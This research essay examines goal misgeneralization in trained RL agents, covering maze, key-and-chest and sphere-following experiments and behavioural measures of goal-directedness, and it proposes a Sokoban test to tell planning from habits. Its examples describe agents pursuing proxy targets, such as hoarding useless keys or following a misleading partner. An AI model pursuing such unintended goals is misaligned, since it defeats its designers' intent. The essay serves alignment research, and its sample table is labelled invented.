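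In the second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line for a reward. The line was placed at random, so the agent couldn't rely on its location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow either the colour or the shape it had learned. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

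The reward was for a yellow diagonal line, so it doesn't determine which test object is right. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. The experiment does show that training left the choice open and the network usually chose by colour.

Either a planner whose target is "something yellow" or an agent that follows corridors leading to yellow would produce this result. To help tell them apart, an experimenter could close the route to the gem partway through a run and open another that starts in the opposite direction. A planner should turn round, while an agent drawn to nearby yellow might stay at the new wall.

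### Keys and chests

In the third kind of game, the agent walks through a maze collecting keys. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, and the agent loses the key and earns a reward. Keys earn nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which left half the keys useless.

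The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The researchers describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys were a step towards the reward but never coincided perfectly with it, unlike the corner or the right-hand end of a level. The agent came across keys more often than rewards, which may have made them easier to learn from.

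Much of this behaviour loses the agent little reward. Its training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 50 steps late is still worth 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, of its full value. The agent loses much more when it never opens the remaining chests. This happened occasionally, because the game displays the collected keys in the top right corner of the picture and the agent would spend the rest of the episode trying to collect the displayed keys.

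The agent's pursuit of keys it already has looks more like a misapplied habit than good planning. If it approaches any picture of a key, it will also approach the pictures that display the keys it has collected. A planner could make the same mistake, but only if its target didn't distinguish displayed keys from real ones and its model of which places it can reach was faulty. The agent's usual key collecting is harder to interpret because the researchers did not report the order in which it collected the keys. A planner should choose an order that keeps the whole walk short, even if this means passing up the nearest key at first, while a simple habit of approaching keys would take the agent to the nearest one each time.

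They also proposed a formal measure for distinguishing goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour, but tested it on artificially generated routes in a simple grid, not on how any of these agents played.

### Shah's gridworlds

Shah and colleagues published the other early collection of examples. In one of their small grid games, Monster Gridworld, the agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when monsters attack it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster attacks an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, which were usually too short for the monsters to run out. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and shields were useless.

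In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent never stops training. As it got better at chopping, it nearly wiped out the trees, and only later learned to leave enough of them standing.

Neither game requires much planning. An agent could get its shields or trees by moving towards the nearest one or by planning a route, and on an open grid the two strategies look much the same. To tell them apart, the researchers would need obstacles that make the nearest shield or tree the wrong one to head for. They do not state whether the gridworld agents had recurrent memory.

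According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an Alignment Forum discussion, the researchers had the mechanism for Monster Gridworld in mind from the beginning. A game designed this way can show that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how often it would occur on its own.

Shah's team also repeated CoinRun with an agent whose network included a 256-unit LSTM. This recurrent agent showed the same failure, but the level design was no better at separating the two accounts, because an agent can run to the right without a plan even if its memory could hold one.

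### The agent that follows a misleading partner

The closest recurrent case is Shah's agent that visits coloured spheres in an order it has to discover. DeepMind (2022) says it did not design this failure, which came out of an earlier imitation project described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The agent has a single-layer LSTM, with 512 units according to the team's 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network of the same size, the agent scored zero, so it needed memory to learn this task.

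The game rewards one cyclic order of the spheres, in either direction. The agent gets +1 for the correct next sphere and −1 for a wrong one. With n spheres, its chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in twelve for five spheres. The agent trained with a partner that knew the order. This partner was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, so the agent learned both to follow it and to remember what the partner had done.

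The researchers measured this with a score that compares the agent's rewards under three conditions:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the partner's total reward. The three A terms are the agent's total reward when the partner is present throughout, absent throughout, or present only for the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing earns E, 0 and E/2 respectively, so it scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers perfectly scores close to 1. In new, empty worlds with four spheres and recorded human demonstrations, the agent scored 0.85.

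That score could reflect a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect memory, so the team also measured the agent's performance after its partner left. The agent kept scoring well for several stretches of 900 steps. In another 1,000 trials, every full cycle the agent completed correctly went in the direction its partner had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned just as much reward.

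When the partner spent the first half of an episode visiting spheres in a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating the wrong route by itself. The simplest habit, staying close to the partner, can't explain this because the partner was gone. The agent must have had something about the route in memory.

Bhoopchand and colleagues were not surprised that the agent followed a misleading partner, since it had met only near-perfect partners in training. They suggest training with noisy partners and partners that have other objectives. The network could also learn to find the right order without help, by trial and error. An agent eventually did so when they trained it on an easier version of the game, which used small, flat worlds with four spheres and did not get harder over time. They do not report whether that agent would follow a misleading partner.

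On the planning account, the main agent remembers the order of the spheres and works out a path to each one in turn, whereas on the heuristics account it retraces a memorised path through the world. The researchers could not tell which was right. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the partner disappears, while keeping their order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would go to the old positions, while one that had memorised the order would go to the new ones.

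Even the second result would not establish planning, because the agent might remember the order of the colours and head straight for the next one. A test for planning would need a layout that the agent's partner had never shown it, with obstacles that force the agent to move away from the next sphere before reaching it.

The team found a "goal neuron" in the agent's memory that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while it is there, whether or not the sphere earns a reward. They did not look for a plan. To support the planning account, researchers would need to find activity that identifies the next sphere before the agent gets there, and show that changing this activity sends the agent somewhere else.

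## Can behaviour alone tell a goal from a set of habits?

The formal measure that Langosco and colleagues tested on artificial routes requires only a record of the agent's moves. If such a record could distinguish an agent that plans from one that follows a set of habits, researchers would not have to look inside the network.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases its measure of agency on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by their goals. A system is a "device" if an observer describes it as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if the observer describes it by the function it optimizes. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating below the set temperature or as an agent that keeps the room near that temperature, and the two descriptions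 are about equally simple.

To choose between the descriptions, the observer calculates how probable each one makes a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and moves. Langosco and colleagues write these probabilities as two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and the second over possible devices d. The prior η is the weight the observer gives each candidate before seeing any moves. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

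P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

By this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The mixture p_agt can also be used to rank the candidate targets, because the updated weight of each reward R is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

What counts as a good explanation depends on the priors. In Langosco's experiment, each candidate reward was for reaching one square of a 20-by-20 grid, and every accessible square had equal weight. The model agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. Suppose a route has 20 steps and only one best move at each. The average of (1 − ε)²⁰ is 1/21, and the right goal has a prior weight of roughly 1/400 or more, so the agent mixture gives the route a probability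 of at least about 1 in 8,400. Choosing moves at random would give it a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

The devices, by contrast, respond only to their last move and the kind of cell in front of them, such as a wall or an empty square. In Orseau's version, the device mixture initially treats all four moves as equally likely in each such context. After n visits to a context, nᵢ of which led to move i, it gives that move a probability of (nᵢ + 1)/(n + 4), so it quickly learns to predict a repetitive reaction.

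Orseau and colleagues compared the agent and device mixtures by negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where lower is better. When a system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scored 18.0 and the agent mixture scored 37.5, worse than the 34.7 expected from random guessing (25 × ln 4). When a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent mixture still predicted better, scoring 72.0 against 83.5 for the device mixture.

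The verdict can also depend on which kinds of agent the observer allows. In one trajectory, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Lower scores are better, and devices scored 64.5 against 92.1 for agents with a single fixed goal. When agents were allowed to switch goals occasionally, their score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. The DRC sometimes leaves a box half-pushed to work on another, so a test that allowed only one fixed destination could misclassify its planning as reactions.

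### The gridworld results

Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of trajectory. In the misgeneralizing case, the goal moved, but the system still took the shortest path to the goal's old position. In the capability failure, the system started somewhere new and moved at random for 50 steps. If it crossed the route it had memorised, it followed that route instead.

| Trajectory | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Reported P(agent) |
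|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

With equal priors, the posterior depends only on the difference between the two scores. For the misgeneralizing policy,

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−15.9)) ≈ 0.9999999

and for the capability failure,

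P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

Rounding can explain why the reported value is 0.0674 rather than 0.047. A posterior of 0.0674 requires a difference of about 2.63, and scores that round to 72 and 69 can differ by between 2 and 4. Scores of 71.8 and 69.2, for example, would give 0.069.

Unequal priors would hardly affect the first result. An observer would end up undecided about the misgeneralizing policy only if they started out believing that devices were about eight million times as likely as agents. For the capability failure, prior odds of 20 to 1 in favour of agents would be enough to leave the observer undecided.

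The capability failure's device score of 69 is almost exactly the score for 50 random guesses among four moves (50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3). The device mixture therefore identified no habits in this trajectory, and it won because the agent mixture did slightly worse than guessing. The experiment shows that the test can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, but the heuristics account is about skilled habits, which are not aimless.

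### A stored rule that counts as an agent

A table could list one move for every square of the grid, so that following the moves leads to the upper right corner by a shortest route from anywhere. A system that looks up its square and makes the listed move does not search, predict or compare anything. Its trajectories match those of a planner that takes the same routes, so it gets the same posterior, close to 1.

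The devices in the experiment could not represent such a table because their input did not include which square they were on. Adding this information would not change the result for a single route. If the route never visits a square twice, every square is a new context, and the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. A 20-step route would then have a description length of 27.7 nats, compared with about 9 for the agent mixture. The test favours "it goes to the corner" because this is a much shorter description than a table of moves, even when the table actually produces the moves.

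Orseau and colleagues call the test's result a subjective probability and did not intend the test to reveal a mechanism. They point out that an entirely reactive system can be easiest to describe by its goal. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays well without the program's tree search. Describing the network as "it wants to win" is much shorter than listing its weights.

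Enlarging the class of devices does not solve the problem either. If the class includes every possible program, it includes programs that plan, and any agent can then be described as a device with a fixed penalty for the added complexity. The distinction between agents and devices therefore depends on how the observer limits the class of devices, and a network trained on Sokoban need not fall within that limit.

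### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the test correctly identifies a goal-directed system, it may not identify the goal. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016). Some rewards are indistinguishable in every environment. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Others would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has seen. "Boxes on crosses" and "boxes on yellow squares" are of the second kind, so an observer can't tell them apart until a test level separates colour from shape.

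A new test rules out some candidate targets but leaves others, as the passable wall in CoinRun did. If the box-pusher chooses yellow squares over crosses, its target could be yellow squares, yellow squares with crosses as a second choice, or any square that is not the colour of the floor.

If any reward is allowed, every policy can be explained perfectly by a reward for making exactly the moves it makes. This is a problem for Armstrong and colleagues' definition, under which an agent misgeneralizes if some reward R′ explains its behaviour in both training and testing, while the intended reward explains it only in training. Read literally, this would include an agent that gets stuck in a corner, since R′ could be a reward for staying there. Langosco's version avoids this by giving such contrived rewards little or no prior weight, but the difficulty is then choosing the prior.

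Knowing the reward would not be enough to predict the agent either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that maximize a known quantity using an internal model of cause and effect. In its example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two possible internal models agree on how often every combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. If a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value, the models' equations give treatment 1 an 80% chance of success and treatment 0 a 20% chance under the first model, but 40% and 80% under the second, so the same past behaviour is compatible with opposite choices.

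They also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the observed data. By the same reasoning, we can't predict from the box-pusher's training behaviour what it will do with a yellow square that has no cross.

The calculation can also take a lot of computation. To score a candidate reward, the observer needs the best moves for that reward in every situation along the trajectory. This is easy in a grid where the situation is just the agent's position. On an open eight-by-eight Sokoban board, four boxes and a player have about 38 million possible arrangements, and four target squares have about 635,000 possible placements. Scoring every set of targets in every arrangement would require about 24 trillion values for one level. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable and that useful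 priors over objectives are hard to define. In practice, an experimenter would have to compare a short list of targets chosen in advance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not require a class of devices. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better a candidate goal predicts the agent's moves than random guessing does.

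The candidate goal is a utility function U. An agent could pursue U with more or less skill, so for every average utility that some policy can achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. In games where the agent sees the whole situation, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q_β(s, a))

Here Q_β(s, a) is a value for making move a in situation s, which takes account of utility and of how random the later moves will be. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it chooses the best move more reliably. MEG uses whichever β best predicts the actual policy π:

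MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/|A|) ) ]

The average E_π is over the trajectories that π produces, and |A| is the number of available moves.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both moves are equally predictable from the cheese's position.

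If the goal is unknown, the method searches a chosen class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, using policies they had computed themselves. As they made the policies more random, MEG fell towards zero both for the true reward and for an unknown goal. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, MEG for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. MEG for an unknown goal stayed higher, because the policies always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted their behaviour better than the broader reward they had been optimized for.

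MEG needs no prior over goals, and rescaling the utility does not change it. But it still depends only on the policy and the environment, so the table of stored moves gets the same score as a planner with the same policy. It also compares a goal only with random guessing. The comparison needed here is with skilled habits, which would beat random guessing too.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also has a non-uniqueness problem. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has maximal MEG towards its own actions, so researchers have to choose which variables a goal may refer to. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" also notes that MEG may be intractable in large environments and can change when the environment does. It suggests that changes in behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, and that understanding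 the learned algorithm might be more reliable still.

### Measures tried on trained models

Several groups have since applied measures of goal-directedness to trained networks, mostly language models. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by optimizing for a randomly chosen reward, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations and should therefore favour policies that look far ahead.

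They estimate such ratios with trained classifiers. For language models, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with a loss computed on either a few tokens or all of them, as a stand-in for sparse and dense rewards. A classifier trained on the models' activations could still distinguish the two kinds of model after fine-tuning on a different set of maths problems. The loss therefore leaves a recognisable trace, but the experiment provided no independent evidence that the trace reflected goal-directedness.

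A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. The tests use Blocksworld, where the model has to measure and stack blocks. A model that measures badly can't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. A similar measure could show that the box-pusher has the skill to fill the crosses but doesn't use it. This would support goal misgeneralization over a capability failure, but it wouldn't show how the agent chooses its moves.

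The most detailed test on a single trained agent combines behaviour with evidence from inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. Its moves became less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, though these changes should have made an agent with a simple habit of moving right less accurate.

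The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from its moves alone whether the key was a second target or only triggered a habit.

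The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. These could be good choices based on a faulty map, but a purely behavioural score would count them as mistakes. The evidence is weak, because the reconstruction was blurry and the model's moves generally matched the real grid better. The researchers also could not establish that the model used this map, because editing activations changed its choices only when done across all layers at once.

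### What behaviour can and cannot establish

The box-pusher's behaviour could show that its moves are directed at a target, if "boxes on yellow squares" predicts them far better than chance or simple reactions do. It could show competence, if the agent keeps getting boxes onto those squares as the levels get harder. It could also rule out a candidate target each time a level separates two that had always occurred together.

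Behaviour can make some mechanisms implausible. The DRC has far fewer parameters than there are possible arrangements of a single open board, so its success on new levels is very unlikely to come from a plain table of moves. But a large set of general habits could be much more compact than a table. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that can achieve many different goals. The DRC was trained for only one kind of goal, though, and an extractable model would not show that the network uses it to compare plans.

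Telling a goal from a set of habits requires evidence from the network's activations and weights. If two networks make the same moves in every situation, any measure based only on those moves will give the same result for both, even if one compares routes by whether they reach yellow squares and the other does not compare routes at all.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside an agent would be enough. They argue that a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and what a probe finds depends on which description the researcher chose. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This is a good reason to report any target together with the alternatives that the test could distinguish from it. But whether a network generates several routes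 and selects one by where it ends is a fact about its computation, which does not depend on how finely an observer describes the goal.

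## How should a test environment be built so that the two accounts predict different behaviour?

A network learns habits from the situations in its training, so a network that relies on habits should fail in some levels where a planner would succeed. An experimenter can build those levels, but it is hard to rule out every other reason an agent might succeed or fail in them.

### Existing experiments

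A limited search found no study that trains a recurrent planner on two targets that always coincide and then separates them. Shah and colleagues tested a recurrent agent under this kind of shift in the coloured-sphere game, but no one has shown that the agent plans. The test remains a proposal for the DRC, and predictions about its outcome are inferred from the network's known mechanism.

The search found one environment suite from 2025 or 2026. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds three of the earlier games as mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The proxy target is a location in Cheese in the Corner and a dish in Cheese on a Dish, where the dish lies under the cheese in training but elsewhere in the test. Keys and Chests again tests whether a mouse collects keys it has no use for. The agents are feed-forward networks that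 see the whole maze at every step, so the results provide no evidence about plans in a hidden state.

The paper is mainly about a training method that favours levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, but its test procedure is more useful here. The researchers scored each agent on levels with the features together and on levels with them apart, and in the second group they also measured how often it reached the proxy. In their ordinary training runs, agents that never or rarely saw the features apart did well in the first group, but in the second they reached the proxy instead of the cheese. A score for the cheese alone could not have distinguished these agents from incompetent ones.

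### Keeping the features together in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define exactly what it means for a training level to leave the choice of target open. Let V(π; θ) be the reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, and let Ṽ(π; θ) be what it would earn if the proxy were rewarded instead. The level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended target:

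argmax_π Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V(π; θ)

Suppose a fraction α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the proxy, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α in reward on average, so training that stops within α of the best score may settle on that policy. In experiments with ordinary training, agents kept going to the wrong target until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

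Longer training lowers the share of levels with separated features needed to stop misgeneralization. In Cheese on a Dish, agents that met separated features in 0.1% of levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. The DRC that Taufeeque's team studied trained for ten times as long, and 0.1% of its training levels would be 900. Even a small bug in the level generator could spoil the experiment, so α should be exactly zero.

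Perfect correlation causes a problem of its own. Suppose the box-pusher receives yellow and cross as two separate grids of zeros and ones, Y and X. A unit in the first layer computes a sum a that includes w_Y·Y + w_X·X for each square it sees. In training Y always equals X, so the two weights have the same gradient with respect to the training loss L:

∂L/∂w_Y = (∂L/∂a)·Y = (∂L/∂a)·X = ∂L/∂w_X

The weights therefore change by the same amount at every update. If both weights start near zero, a lone yellow square and a lone cross will each produce about half the signal that a full target produced in training. The agent might then have no clear preference between them, or might ignore both.

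Results from Cheese on a Dish fit this reasoning. When a single channel of the input showed the dish, all the training methods were fairly resistant to misgeneralization. Extra copies of that channel made the ordinary method much more susceptible, and the main experiments used six. With six yellow channels and one for the cross, yellow would supply about 6/7, or 86%, of the learned signal. (This figure is an inference from the gradients, not a measurement, and it ignores the random starting weights.)

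Copying the yellow channel builds in the wrong preference. This is not a problem when studying how an agent reaches a wrong target once it has one, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of how often goal misgeneralization arises.

### Separating them and changing nothing else

The safest way to make a test level is to start from a level with full targets and move only the crosses. The original is the control level, and the altered copy is the split level. The walls, boxes, player and yellow squares stay where they were, so any solution that puts the boxes on yellow works in both. For one illustration, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed across 122 levels, moved only the cheese, and mapped the positions at which each agent failed.

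Their main test sets came from separate random generators. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner, but only about 7% of levels with the cheese placed at random. A perfect cheese-seeker would therefore score about 11 percentage points higher on the second set. The researchers allow for this by comparing against agents trained entirely on separated levels.

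A mouse that seeks the corner faces the opposite bias. According to the paper's description of the generator, a wall occupies the corner in a quarter of the separated levels. If the corner is cut off in 18% of the rest, the mouse can reach it in 0.75 × 0.82 ≈ 62% of levels, compared with 82% when the cheese is in the corner. Even a mouse that reaches the corner whenever it can would therefore look a quarter less competent after the shift.

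In Sokoban, the experimenter would use a conventional solver to check each split level in advance, and keep it only if one solution fills the yellow squares and another fills the crosses. With four boxes, four yellow squares and four separate crosses, no final position can satisfy both targets. This condition is stricter than the suite's definition of a distinguishing level, which requires only that *some* policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended target. A level can meet that definition even if a mouse on its way to the corner might run over the cheese by accident.

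The two solutions should also be about equally long. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC's choice between two routes depends on which one connects a box to a target first, because its kernels extend a path by only a few squares per tick. If the crosses were usually nearer, boxes might end up on them for that reason alone. Solution length is also a better measure of difficulty for this network than the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels with longer solutions needed more thinking steps, but the A* count did not correlate with thinking time.

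### Detours and pushes that cannot be undone

On split levels with open routes, habits triggered by yellow would succeed as often as a plan, so the test needs levels where the obvious push is a mistake. The layout below is a one-box example enclosed by walls. A real test level would have three more boxes and their squares.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | | | | | | |
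| **Row 2** | | | | player | | | |
| **Row 3** | cross | wall | | box | | wall | yellow |
| **Row 4** | | | wall | | wall | | |
| **Row 5** | | | | | | | |

The player can step left, step down and push the box right, towards the yellow square. These three moves lose the level, because the box then has a wall to its right and another below it, and no push can free it.

On the correct route, the player first walks away and round the outside to the square below the box, which takes ten moves. The player then pushes the box up into row 2, further from the yellow square, walks round to its left, and pushes it three squares to the right. Finally, the player climbs above the box and pushes it down onto yellow. The solution takes 19 moves, including five pushes, and no shorter solution exists.

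The layout is symmetrical, so the route to the cross also takes 19 moves and has its own trap. The matching control level has the same route to the yellow square, but the cross lies on that square and the left end of row 3 is bare floor.

An agent that pushes boxes towards nearby yellow squares will push a box into the right-hand trap. An agent that plans a route to yellow should avoid the trap, just as the DRC sometimes abandons an obvious route in ordinary levels when it turns out to be blocked. The first push is therefore worth recording separately from the final result. A box in the right-hand trap suggests that the agent is attracted to yellow but has no workable plan, and a box in the left-hand trap suggests the same for the cross.

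### Which kind of shift suits the DRC?

Earlier experiments have used locations, visual features and instrumental objects as proxies. Taufeeque and colleagues' findings about the DRC's weights suggest that a visual feature is the best choice for that network, although no one has tested this.

The DRC's encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between them, so the researchers could merge it with the weights that feed a gate of the recurrent layers. Each resulting kernel is nine squares wide and maps the colours on the board directly to the path channels. Some of these kernels start the backward part of a route beside a target. If yellow supplies most of the signal, routes in a split level should start at yellow squares. The kernels that extend, turn and prune routes take the path channels as input, not the picture, so they should work as they did in training.

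The agent could still look incompetent even if yellow set its destination. If the starting kernels responded mainly to yellow, but the negative signals that stop a route at its target responded mainly to crosses, routes would run past the yellow squares. Boxes that repeatedly pass over yellow squares would indicate this.

A location would be a poor proxy. A convolutional kernel uses the same weights everywhere, so it can recognise a corner only by nearby walls or the edge of the board. If targets were always in the upper right during training, the DRC might still start routes from target pixels and follow the targets correctly when they moved, leaving no misgeneralization to study. It might instead learn a fixed preference for that region in its output stage, which has separate weights for each square. Langosco's mazes and Cheese in the Corner show that networks with convolutional layers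 can learn a location, but in a DRC, learning one would probably bypass the route-building mechanism that makes the network interesting.

An instrumental object such as a key would need a new rule, because ordinary Sokoban has nothing to collect. The DRC would have to learn channels for it, and no one knows what those would look like. Success at the proxy is also harder to define. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to settle for measuring the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Collecting extra keys is not always a mistake, because it is sometimes better to fetch a second key before opening the first chest. Finding the best score in a level with three keys and ten chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders.

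### The box-pusher experiment

For the full experiment, the DRC needs an input that can show yellow and cross separately. The version Taufeeque's team trained receives one pixel per square, with a single colour for each type of tile, so its input can't show a drawn cross. The agent Bush and colleagues studied receives seven numbers per square instead of a picture, and this format is easy to extend by giving yellow and cross their own channels. Both would then stay visible when a box or the player stands on them.

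The reward depends only on crosses, as usual. In every training level, all four targets are yellow squares with a cross. The experimenter also removes from training one family of levels that need a detour, such as those where pushing the box directly towards a target traps the box and the correct first push moves it further away.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent plays four groups of levels with similar solution lengths:

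- *Familiar controls* have full targets and routes like those in training.
- *Detour controls* have full targets and require the kind of detour that training left out.
- *Familiar split levels* have yellow and cross on different squares, with familiar routes.
- *Detour split levels* have yellow and cross on different squares and require the unfamiliar detour to reach either.

The proxy solve rate is the share of levels in which all four boxes stand on yellow squares at some point within the usual limit of 120 steps. In controls, this is the solve rate. The experimenter would also count the levels in which all four boxes reach crosses, and the number of boxes on each kind of square at the end. An agent that leaves two boxes on yellow squares and two on crosses may accept either feature, and a low proxy solve rate would not show this.

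The main measure is the proxy solve rate on detour split levels divided by the solve rate on familiar controls. All the numbers in this table are invented to show what three different networks might do.

| What drives the network | Familiar controls | Detour controls | Familiar split levels | Detour split levels | Gain from thinking in detour split levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning toward yellow | 80% | 78% | 77% | 74% | 5 points |
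| Habits triggered by yellow | 80% | 25% | 76% | 22% | none |
| Planning toward full targets, habits for lone yellow squares | 80% | 78% | 76% | 22% | none |

The ratio is 74/80 ≈ 0.93 for the first network and 22/80 ≈ 0.28 for the other two. A high ratio means that the agent reaches the wrong target almost as reliably as it reached the right one, even by routes that it never practised. A low ratio has more than one possible cause, which is why the experiment needs detour controls. They divide the ratio into two factors, the effect of the detour and the effect of separating the features:

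22/80 = (25/80) × (22/25) ≈ 0.31 × 0.88 for the second network

22/80 = (78/80) × (22/78) ≈ 0.98 × 0.28 for the third

The second network loses most of its success on levels that need an unfamiliar detour, whatever the target looks like. The third can make the detour to a full target but not to a yellow square alone. A weak signal from lone yellow squares, or competition from the crosses, could also produce this pattern. Detour levels with yellow squares and no crosses would help separate these two explanations, because they remove the competition but leave the signal weak.

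The experiment also needs reference agents. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues compared their main agent with a random one and with agents trained on longer episodes. For the box-pusher, a DRC trained on split levels with yellow rewarded would show how high the proxy solve rate can go, and one trained on split levels with crosses rewarded would show that the same architecture can solve those levels as intended. The experimenter can also adapt Langosco's invisible-coin baseline by repainting the yellow squares as floor and counting how many boxes still end up there.

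### Why a gain from thinking is informative

Only the hidden state changes during thinking steps, so if the proxy solve rate rises afterwards, the computation in those steps must have helped the agent put boxes on yellow. In the invented data, six thinking steps raise the first network's rate on detour split levels from 74% to 79%.

A similar gain on control levels would not show which target the agent used the extra computation to reach, because yellow and cross coincide there. If thinking time raised the number of levels solved at the *crosses* on split levels, where the two are in different places, the agent might be planning toward the intended target and going to yellow only when it acts too soon. This would be close to the opposite of the planning account of the failure, although the agent's play without thinking steps could look the same.

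Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions can make a planner with a wrong goal reach that goal more often. Thinking time should have a similar effect without any change to the weights. In ordinary levels, it helps the DRC avoid greedy first pushes like the trap in the layout above. If the agent is planning toward yellow, thinking time should therefore make that push less common, and the boxes saved should go to yellow.

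A 5-point gain is small enough to need many levels. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 detour split levels twice, with and without thinking steps. If thinking rescues 80 levels and loses 30, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of

√(80 + 30 − 50²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 1.0 point

so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7 points. With only 200 levels and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.5 to 9.5. Differences between training runs come on top of this, so several networks with different random starting weights would be better than one.

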